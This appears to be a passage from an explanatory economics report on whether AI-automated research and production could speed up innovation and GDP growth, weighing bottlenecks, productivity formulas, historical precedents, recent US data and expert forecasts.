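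In the same survey, about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. For example, a biologist with twice as many hypotheses but the same laboratory can't test any more of them than before. Benjamin Jones's argument about bottlenecks predicts this shift.

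A longer queue can still lead to more discoveries if AI helps scientists choose what to test. Suppose one in a hundred candidate drugs works, but one in twenty of those an AI model ranks highest does. A laboratory that tested only the top-ranked drugs would find five times as many working drugs with the same number of experiments. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews several studies of this kind of help. In drug research, AI speeds up discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and in firms with enough expertise to recognise its false leads.

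AI can sometimes replace an experiment altogether. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists otherwise have to determine in the laboratory. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that, after its release, basic research grew more on proteins whose structures had been unknown than on those with known structures. The system removed a slow step that had kept scientists out of these areas. But it removed only that step, and drug companies still have to test the drugs they design with it in patients.

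Natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, according to another study that Bazzichi and colleagues cite, but the range of topics studied has narrowed by 4.6%. The difference in output probably overstates AI's effect, since productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. The narrowing is small, but it suggests that scientists may prefer questions with plenty of data, where AI works best. If many of them crowd into the same topics, they will duplicate each other's work, and λ in the ideas production function will fall.

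Bazzichi and colleagues also find that automation could make research less ambitious. In their model, AI makes it easier for firms to combine ideas from distant fields, which is risky but can lead to radical inventions. It also helps their rivals, so each invention earns money for less time, as in Aghion and colleagues' model. Under some conditions, firms therefore aim for more radical inventions as f starts to rise, then switch to safer, smaller ones as it rises further. Knowledge can still grow faster because inventions come more often, but a high automated share does not guarantee faster growth.

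### Can researchers replace computing power?

AI research has its own version of the laboratory bottleneck, because experiments on new models take computing power. If the stock of computers were fixed, progress would depend on how well extra thinking could make up for a shortage of experiments. Extra thinking might help researchers design smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, or learn more from each result.

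Suppose thinking and computing are equally important, and thinking increases a thousandfold while computing stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 2, research effort rises about 270-fold. If σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, it rises only 2.9-fold. If σ is zero, it doesn't rise at all.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from AI companies' choices. When computing gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company buys more computing per researcher, and the size of the shift indicates how easily it can substitute one for the other. Their estimates run from almost no substitution to easy substitution, depending on how they measure computing.

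An example with invented numbers shows how the same data can support both answers. Suppose that over several years the price of a calculation falls by three quarters relative to researchers' pay, companies buy 16 times as much computing per researcher, and training the newest models comes to take 16 times as many calculations.

| | At the start | Several years later |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a calculation | 1 | ¼ |
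| Calculations per researcher | 1 | 16 |
| Calculations in one full-size experiment | 1 | 16 |
| Price of one full-size experiment | 1 | 4 |
| Full-size experiments per researcher | 1 | 1 |

If we count calculations, the price falls fourfold and use rises 16-fold. Since 16 is 4 squared, σ is 2. If we instead count full-size experiments, the price rises fourfold, but companies run as many per researcher as before. They did not replace any experiments with people, so σ is zero.

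The right measure depends on whether researchers need to test ideas on models as large as the ones they want to build. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive for this reason, among others. If small experiments are a good guide to large models, a fixed stock of computers can support many more researchers. But if ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, adding researchers without adding computers would speed up progress very little. The truth is probably in between and may vary by kind of idea.

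METR saw no evidence that computing power for experiments would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current one. The industry's total computing power is also more than tripling every year. Even if computing power doesn't limit progress during such rapid growth, it could if the growth stopped, which is when machine researchers would have to sustain an explosion by themselves.

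### Measuring the share

No one has published a direct measure of f for any field. Tadepalli estimates how fast f changes in AI research from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of 96 test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

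That rate is too fast to believe. It implies that machines take over about 92% of the remaining human work every year, compared with the 1.7% a year that ChatGPT estimated for US private business. If people had done half of AI research two years ago, they would now be doing about 0.3% of it. Yet METR found that people at Anthropic were still in charge of the work and AI was mostly assisting them. The most likely explanation is that the test tasks are cleaner than real research, and that an AI that succeeds half the time still needs a person. The test is also becoming less useful. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

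A better approach would be to list the tasks and see whether people or AI do them. Anthropic has sorted its research on models into 378 categories, weighted each category by staff time, and rated how far AI has automated it. But it publishes only the overall shares, so Tadepalli could not use the list. If several companies published such ratings every few months, economists could calculate θ, the rate at which machines take over the remaining tasks, instead of inferring it from test scores. The ratings would need to separate tasks that AI finishes alone from tasks where it only helps, because only the first kind frees people to do something else. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another direct measure, the share of technical advances that AI produced.

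For fields that rely on experiments, the most useful measure would be output per experiment. AI companies could report how much their models improved per unit of computing spent on experiments, and compare teams that use AI heavily with teams that don't. If the heavy users got much more improvement from the same computing, and not just more ideas than they could test, extra thinking would be replacing experiments. Medicine already has a measure of this kind in Bloom and colleagues' figure for the years of life gained per published cancer trial. If AI is getting better at choosing which treatments to test, the long fall in that figure should reverse, though trials take so long that the change would not show for years.

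## How quickly does invention become output?

A drug that AI helps to discover adds nothing to output until it passes its trials and someone builds a plant to make it. Forecasts of an AI boom often merge the claim that ideas will come faster with the claim that gross domestic product (GDP) will grow faster. AI could double the stock of useful ideas with little change in GDP growth if firms were slow to use the ideas or people spent little on the results.

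Moll and Imas (2026) make this argument in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, even though they think an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun. Moll is a macroeconomist, and Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work people do.) Moll and Imas think growth above 10% a year in advanced economies is extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which is still more than twice the usual US rate.

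They recommend deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate.

| Growth per year | Size of the economy after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

If growth takes time to speed up, it has to be faster later to reach the same output. Suppose growth stays at 2% a year for the first five years. Doubling the economy within fifteen years then takes 6.1% a year for the other ten, and a tenfold rise takes nearly 25% a year.

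This arithmetic helps catch careless forecasts, but it is not evidence about what an economy can do. China's official figures imply that its output rose roughly 17-fold in the three decades after 1978, which would have sounded just as implausible in 1978.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas agree that double-digit growth is possible in theory, since machines that could do workers' jobs would remove the limit set by a fixed workforce. They argue that it would happen in practice only if five conditions all held:

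1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Partial automation would fall well short of 10% annual growth. In The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), a columnist at Oxford supposes that AI doubles productivity in manufacturing, law and banking. These make up about 20% of the US and British economies, so total output rises by only 20%. Even that is generous, because it requires people to want twice as many cars and contracts. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, the equation for building houses gives 11%. Spread over ten years, a gain of 11% to 20% would add 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, which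 would be a historic boom.

Spending could also shift from automated goods to messy jobs that machines handle badly or materials that stay scarce, as in Baumol's cost disease. Imas told the podcaster Patel in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value comes partly from a person being involved would probably stay scarce too. If automated goods receive half of all spending and everything else grows by 1% a year, automated goods have to grow by 19% a year to bring total growth to 10%. If they receive a fifth, they have to grow by 46%. The condition that automated goods keep a large share of spending seems the most likely to fail, given that computers' share of income has been falling.

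The worry that there will be too few buyers is weaker. The writer Martin Ford, quoted in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, a post on Imas's blog, argues that a mass-production economy must decline once machines take most jobs, because the workers are also the customers. But when a machine replaces a worker, the saved wages become profit or lower prices, and whoever gains can spend or invest the money. A danger remains if owners spend everything on more machines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) describes how production would then outrun consumption and profits would collapse, as with China's empty housing developments. Governments and central banks can make up a temporary shortage of demand, so this looks more like a cause of recessions than a permanent limit.

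Cyberattacks would have to keep getting worse to keep lowering growth. If they cost a constant 2% of GDP each year, they would lower growth only in the year they began. To lower growth by 2 percentage points every year, the damage would have to rise by about 2% of GDP every year.

Explosive progress in technology may not be necessary for growth above 10%, because Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about cheap AI workers doesn't depend on new ideas. If automation reached every job, growth could pass 10% without a research explosion, though one would make it faster still. Moll and Imas's list is therefore stricter than necessary. It explains their doubts about 10% but not why 4–5% is the right baseline, and they say they are not making a forecast.

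### How one formula gives 0.07 and 0.7

Much lower estimates come from a formula that the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied to AI in 2024. It adds up what AI would save on existing work:

TFP gain over ten years = share of tasks AI could affect × share of those where using it pays × saving on labour costs × labour's share of costs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets of inputs.

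| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those where using it pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| Points of TFP growth per year | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 |

In Acemoglu's version, a task that costs $100 includes $53.50 of wages, and AI saves 27% of the wages, or about $14.40. AI could affect 20% of tasks, and firms make this saving on 23% of those, which is 4.6% of the economy. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives an overall saving of 0.66%.

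The gap comes from differences in several inputs. Acemoglu's 20% matches a study of which tasks language models could speed up, while Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study of the abilities that each job requires. For the share of tasks where AI is profitable, both start from a finding that US firms would gain from using AI in only 23% of tasks that involve computer vision. Acemoglu keeps that figure for the whole decade, while Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises it to about 50%. To estimate the saving from AI, Acemoglu averages studies of customer service staff and analysts, and Aghion and Bunel add a study in which programmers became 56% more productive.

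Aghion and Bunel's 50% is the better choice, since computing costs will not stay fixed for ten years. Their 60% is more doubtful, because AI can have abilities that a job requires and still be unable to do the job's tasks. Using the lowest and then the highest plausible value of every input, they get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper that also accounts for the speed of adoption, estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points.

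In work for Anthropic this year, Korinek, Jones and three colleagues used a similar formula with different numbers. In their extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it in 60% of cases, and it more than doubles productivity where they do. TFP rises by 13.4% in six years, or 2.1 points a year, about thirty times Acemoglu's figure. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, GDP ends up 32% higher than it would be without AI, and its growth reaches 15% a year. GDP gains more than twice as much as TFP, presumably because firms also buy many more machines and computers.

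### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only cheaper ways of doing existing work. If AI halves the time an engineer spends writing reports, the formula counts the saving, but it leaves out a better battery that AI helps the engineer invent. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge this gap. They expect cheaper work to stop raising growth once every firm has adopted AI, while faster discovery would raise growth permanently. In semi-endogenous theory, the permanent rise would occur only if AI's contribution to research kept increasing.

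The inputs also describe AI as it was in 2024 or earlier. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, objects that Acemoglu in effect assumed AI would stay at its 2023 level for ten years. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks the best models can complete has grown roughly a hundredfold since mid-2024.

In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over a decade, with firms profitably automating only about 5% of tasks (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). He thinks that most studies of AI measure easy, well-defined tasks, and that huge gains would need "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. His dispute with Binder is therefore mainly about whether such an AI is coming, which the formula cannot predict.

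The formula also cannot produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. If AI could do every task at no cost, the first three inputs would all be 100% and TFP would rise by labour's share, 57%. Spread over ten years, that is 4.6% a year, after which the gains would end. The formula leaves out the reinvestment of output in more machines or research, so its low results are good estimates of the savings from limited AI but weak evidence against explosive growth.

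### Steam, electricity and computers

Past technologies took decades to raise productivity, even after they worked well.

| Technology | Early milestone | When productivity growth rose | Yearly growth before, during and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's engine patent, 1769 | Britain, around 1830 | no separate figure |
| Electricity | first public power stations, 1880s | Europe, 1921–32 | 1.8%, 3.1%, 1.4% |
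| Computers | first microprocessor, 1971 | US, 1996–2007 | 1.4%, 2.2%, 1.0% |

The figures for electricity and computers come from Aghion and Bunel and measure labour productivity. The date for steam comes from the economist Thomas Philippon, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's essay. He found that British income per person began to grow faster around 1830, but steam was only one of the changes under way then.

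Electricity shows why the delays were so long. In a water-powered mill, one central shaft drove every machine, so owners had to put similar machines side by side. Early electric factories kept that layout and gained little. In the 1910s, small motors let each machine run by itself. Owners could then arrange machines more efficiently, which led to the assembly line. Most of the benefit came from redesigning the factory, which took far longer than buying the motors.

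Redesign can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose a firm of 100 people moves ten of them from making goods to reorganising the work around AI. Measured output per worker falls by 10% until the new system is running, because the statistics mostly do not count reorganisation as output. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who has studied the J-curve, thinks the US is moving from the investment phase to the "harvest phase".

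The gains, when they came, were modest. An extra 1.3 points of growth a year for twelve years made European workers about 17% more productive, and some of that was probably recovery from the First World War. Computers made American workers about 10% more productive. Aghion and Bunel base their other estimate on these two waves, and in it AI adds 0.8 to 1.3 points a year for a decade. Around the start of the century, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that progress in computing would soon push US growth above 3.5% a year. Growth averaged only about 2% from 2002 to 2024, according to an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation.

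Philippon's data also suggest that TFP rises by a fixed amount each year, and that a technology such as electricity raises that amount once. If TFP starts at 100 and gains 1 point a year, its growth rate falls from 1% to 0.5% over a century. If AI tripled the yearly gain when TFP was at 100, growth would jump to 3%, then fall to 1.5% after about 33 years. This pattern fits the long slowdown after each wave of technology, but the evidence for it comes from only a few such increases.

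Aghion and Bunel infer that AI should start to raise productivity in the next few years, because electricity took thirty years to do so and machine learning became prominent in the 1990s. Counting instead from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would move the gains to the 2050s.

### Could AI spread faster?

There are good reasons to expect a shorter delay this time. Firms can start using AI on computers and networks they already own, without rebuilding anything first. Binder notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. He also expects AI that could do a whole job to spread more like a wave of skilled workers than like cars or trains. An employer can give a new worker the old worker's duties without redesigning the office. Moll and Imas reject this comparison, and the history of electricity supports them, since factories that only swapped their old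 power source for electricity gained little.

Many firms use AI, but so far they use it lightly. Nicholas Bloom and several coauthors surveyed 6,000 executives about AI. According to a Princeton summary (2026), about 70% of firms use it, and the executives who use it do so for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. They also reported little effect on productivity over the past three years. If AI makes someone twice as fast at 1.5 hours of work a week, it saves that person 45 minutes, or about 2% of the week. How soon output rises therefore depends more on which tasks and how many hours of work firms hand over to AI than on how many firms have adopted it.

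Slow adoption would delay the gain in output from AI but would not change its eventual size. If AI reaches the level of a skilled worker in 2035 and firms take twenty years to adopt it fully, the yearly gains would look like ordinary growth. Unlimited cognitive work with σ at 0.5 would raise output by 50%, which adds 8.4% a year if spread over five years but only 2% a year over twenty.

### How fast could machines build more machines?

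Binder, a researcher at the foundation Coefficient Giving, argues that AI that could do all human cognitive work could also control robots, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock, not counting the costs of power, repairs and computing.

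He then estimates how fast an automated economy could copy itself, using US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose an economy without workers has $50 of equipment and produces $100 of goods a year, using up $50 of materials, power and parts. The remaining $50 buys a second set of equipment, so output doubles in a year. If people consume half of that $50, output grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 20 months.

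Binder gets almost the same doubling times from the real tables. Physical output could double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction. It could double in 20 months if the economy reinvested half its output. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, because extra factories would have no workers to run them.

Growth would be slower at the start, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder calculates that overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

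Binder thinks natural resources would do little to slow this, because mining is only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. He also thinks a few jobs machines cannot do would matter little at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. In practice, retraining would take years, so the shortage would begin much earlier.

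Critics say that large projects cannot move this fast. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that chip factories and power stations take a long time to build and depend on scarce resources that also take years to supply. *Explosive Growth Bet*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, raises the political objection that output cannot double in a year if builders wait a decade for permits.

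The effect of such delays is possible to calculate. If every plant takes L years from payment to production, the plants opening today were paid for by the smaller economy of L years ago. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = r × e^(−g × L)

where r is the growth rate without delays, here a doubling every year (r = 0.69).

| Delay between payment and production | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
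| None | 1 year | 100% |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 56% |
| 2 years | 2 years | 41% |
| 5 years | 3.1 years | 25% |
| 10 years | 4.6 years | 16% |

If every plant took ten years to come online, the automated economy could not double every year, but it would still grow by 16% a year. Delays are therefore a strong argument against an explosion within a few years of AGI, but a weak one against an explosion ever happening. Even *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a skeptical paper, generously allows for chip production to grow by 85% a year for 15 years, a 10,000-fold increase.

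Governments could also refuse permits altogether, which would cap the number of plants instead of delaying them. Binder replies that the factories would move to places that allow them, and that no country could let itself fall behind. That is plausible for a single factory, but his calculation needs all 402 industries, and few permissive places have more than a fraction of them.

All of this depends on machines doing every physical job. Binder says current AI is not close to AGI, and the robots he describes fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. His calculation is good evidence about how fast a fully automated economy could grow, but no evidence about when one will exist.

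### What GDP fails to count

Binder does not convert his estimates of physical output into GDP, because prices would collapse once machines made everything. GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending, so if factory output doubled in a year but made up 5% of spending, it would add only 5 percentage points to growth. Factories would have a much larger weight in an economy that kept reinvesting most of its output, so the same machines could produce very different GDP growth depending on how their owners used them.

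New products make measured growth harder to interpret. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that we cannot determine from theory alone whether full automation would raise measured growth if it also brought new goods. Suppose the output of existing goods grows by 30% a year, and then new goods appear that take half of all spending but grow by only 5% a year. Measured growth falls to 17.5%, although people have more of the old goods and can buy the new ones too. The arrival of the new goods also adds little to measured growth, because statisticians have no quantity from the previous year to compare it with.

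Free services cause a similar problem. If someone who would have paid a lawyer $300 for a will gets an equally good one from an AI subscription they already have, spending falls by $300, but only the lawyer is worse off. Aghion and Bunel mention research attributing part of the weak growth of the smartphone era to mismeasurement, and other research suggesting that digital inventions mostly improved entertainment.

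People could also take their gains as free time. If output per hour rose by 30% and everyone worked 23% fewer hours, GDP would not change.

Health may be the largest benefit that GDP leaves out. The Korea Times columnist expects longer lives to be among AI's earliest benefits, through faster drug discovery and better management of diseases such as diabetes. GDP includes what patients and governments spend on the drugs, but not the extra years of life. Longer lives could even slow GDP growth, because a larger elderly population would draw more workers into care, where productivity rises slowly.

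## What growth data, forecasts and bets show so far

GDP leaves out some of what AI may bring, but growth of 10% or 30% a year would be hard to miss in the statistics, and there is no sign of it so far. US output grew by 2.1% in 2025, according to MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026), and in September the Federal Reserve projected 2.3% for 2026.

### US growth in 2025 and 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the latest quarter, July to September, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow in a year if the quarter's pace lasted, so output rose by about 1.1% in the three months.

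Quarterly growth rates swing too much to reveal a change in the trend. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. The bureau's first estimate for the latest quarter was 3.4%. According to the Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because statisticians had new figures for software prices. The next estimate, due on 23 December, could change the number again.

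Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better guide because it leaves out growth from people working more hours. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports a 3.6% annual rate for the third quarter, with output up 3.7% and hours up only 0.1%. Over four quarters, productivity rose 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

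That is a real improvement, but growth over the past year was no faster than the average since 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that AI's effect on total productivity has been small and that the pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

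TFP tracks idea growth more closely than labour productivity does, because it also removes the effect of having more machines. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version that also removes the effect of working existing people and equipment harder. This version grew by only 0.07% in the four quarters to early 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. One year of TFP is a noisy measure, and the productivity J-curve would push it down while firms reorganise. Still, such low growth is evidence against the view that AI has already sped up innovation across the economy.

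### Why spending on AI is not faster innovation

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Furman (2026) estimates that the boom in AI spending, which people often cite as proof that AI is transforming growth, had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. He puts spending on data centres and the equipment in them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. To estimate its effect, he used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to compare the actual economy with one in which this spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By that quarter, the spending above trend had reached 1.3% of GDP.

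The gap comes almost entirely from imports. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on foreign goods, mostly computers. If an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100, and American output does not change. The rise in share prices that came with the boom has added about as much to GDP as the investment did after subtracting imports, because richer shareholders spend more. Together, the two raised GDP by about 0.6%.

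The 0.3% is a one-time rise in the level of GDP, spread over about two years, so it adds roughly 0.15 points to growth in each year. The research firm Capital Economics has a higher estimate of about 0.3 points from AI investment in 2025 and expects a similar amount this year, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*.

An older and much more dramatic estimate still circulates. Furman calculated that growth in early 2025 would have been close to zero without investment in data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). His calculation removed the investment but not the imports that supplied it, so it does not show what would have happened without the investment boom.

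Spending on data centres would not show that ideas were arriving faster even if every server were made in the US. GDP includes the construction of a data centre whether or not anyone ever invents anything with it, just as it included the laying of railways and fibre-optic cables. If machines receive 35% of income and firms add 2% to their stock of machines, output rises by about 0.7% with no new ideas, and TFP growth is zero.

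If the case for machine researchers is right, the buildout should lead to more ideas, because computers are part of research effort. But the spending measures research inputs and the returns investors hope for, not research output. Furman thinks AI is beginning to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### What economists and forecasters expect

The most careful survey of expectations is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

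The respondents forecast US growth in general and then again under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Laboratories that run themselves make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
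- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers cut years of work to months or days.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as a person. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Each cell in the table shows the median forecast of yearly GDP growth for 2025–29, followed by the one for 2045–49.

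| Group | Overall forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5%, 2.5% | 2.0%, 2.0% | 2.6%, 2.8% | 3.3%, 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5%, 3.0% | 2.3%, 2.6% | 3.0%, 4.0% | 3.7%, 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5%, 2.5% | 2.2%, 2.2% | 2.6%, 2.6% | 3.7%, 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4%, 3.0% | 2.0%, 2.2% | 2.7%, 3.0% | 3.5%, 4.5% |

The forecast in the rapid column is surprisingly low. Even if machines beat people at most work, the median economist expects only 3.5% growth after fifteen to twenty years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, lists the economists' reasons. They expect firms to adopt AI slowly, and they mention shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars, and the possibility that AI causes unrest or a catastrophe.

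Slow adoption is a good reason for a low forecast for 2030 but a weaker one for the late 2040s. The economists also expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario, but that would lower workforce growth by only about half a percentage point a year. An economist who forecasts 3.5% must either believe that some essential tasks will stay slow for decades or not be taking the scenario quite literally, and the answers don't show which.

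The TFP forecasts imply faster innovation than the GDP figures suggest. The median economist expects TFP growth to rise from about 1.0% to 1.5% a year by 2050, and to 2.5% in the rapid scenario. With β at 3.1 and λ at 1, research effort would have to grow by nearly 5% a year to sustain 1.5%, and by nearly 8% to sustain 2.5%, which is more than population growth can supply. So even these cautious forecasts fit best with machines doing a growing share of research, unless ideas have become easier to find than Bloom and colleagues estimated.

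The AI specialists' forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of them gave a central forecast of at least 10% for the late 2040s, and another quarter gave about 3% or less. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists disagree mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how capable AI will become. If so, better AI will not settle the argument until people can observe its economic effects.

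The survey has two weaknesses. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues invited finished it, although adjusting for the economists' experience and region changed the results little. It also closed in February, before AI proved several famous mathematical results this autumn, so the same people might now give the rapid scenario more than 14%.

### What AI companies forecast

Moll and Imas collect much higher forecasts from people who work or have worked at AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February that AI could raise growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment fund, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to plan for repeated doublings of the economy in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100%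 a year.

In Anthropic's own economic model, growth reaches double digits only in the "extreme" scenario and stays well within single digits in the "modest" and "substantial" ones. Chief executive Dario Amodei's figure of 10–15% therefore corresponds to the most aggressive of the three scenarios.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions, a prospect Clark also called outlandish, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Furman's figures imply a GDP of about $34 trillion today, so reaching $44 trillion in four years would require about 7% annual growth.

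Clark's figure is extraordinary only if it excludes inflation. In the third quarter, GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% before adjusting for inflation, and at that pace it would reach about $43 trillion by the end of 2030 even without a singularity. His figure almost certainly excludes inflation, because it matches the result of Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which GDP ends up a third higher than it would be without AI. But readers who compare it with unadjusted GDP in 2030 could wrongly conclude that the forecast had come true.

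Companies that sell AI benefit from high forecasts, which help them justify their spending and attract investors. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, from the investment newsletter Klement on Investing, suggests that "talking your own book" may partly explain the forecasts of even the AI specialists in Karger and colleagues' survey. That is a reason to discount these forecasts but not to ignore them, since company staff see unreleased models before others do.

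Economists have weaker incentives, but they also face consequences for being wrong in a way that few of their peers are. An economist who forecast 2.5% growth and missed a growth explosion would be wrong along with nearly the whole profession. Imas expects no double-digit growth soon, despite working for Google DeepMind, which would gain from optimism.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Forecasts depend on judgement, so William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, looked for signs that an explosion should leave in the data before it arrives. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus starts from σ, the elasticity of substitution. Ever cheaper computing can make growth explode only if it can replace other inputs easily, which means a σ above 1. In that case several trends should appear early:

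- Productivity growth speeds up.
- Capital's share of income rises, because owners of machines earn more of the total.
- The stock of capital grows faster than output.
- Computers and software make up a growing share of that capital.
- Wages grow faster, because each worker has more machines to work with.
- Information products take a growing share of spending even as they get cheaper.

Nordhaus ran seven tests on US data, and five of them pointed away from a singularity. The two that pointed towards one were the rise in capital's share and the growing weight of computers and software. Both trends were so slow that, if they continued, a singularity would still be about a century away.

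The same two signs are stronger today. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts labour's share of output at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947, The Tribune reports. Spending on data centres has also shifted investment heavily towards computing. According to Furman, private investment in everything else has fallen from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP since 2023–24.

The other tests give less support for a singularity. Productivity growth is higher than it was before the pandemic, but it isn't clearly rising now. Hourly pay rose by only 1.0% after inflation over the past year, about half as fast as productivity. Business investment is at its highest share of GDP since 1982, so capital may soon grow faster than output, but a few years of heavy investment are too few to establish a trend. AI products are taking a growing share of spending, though from a very small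 base.

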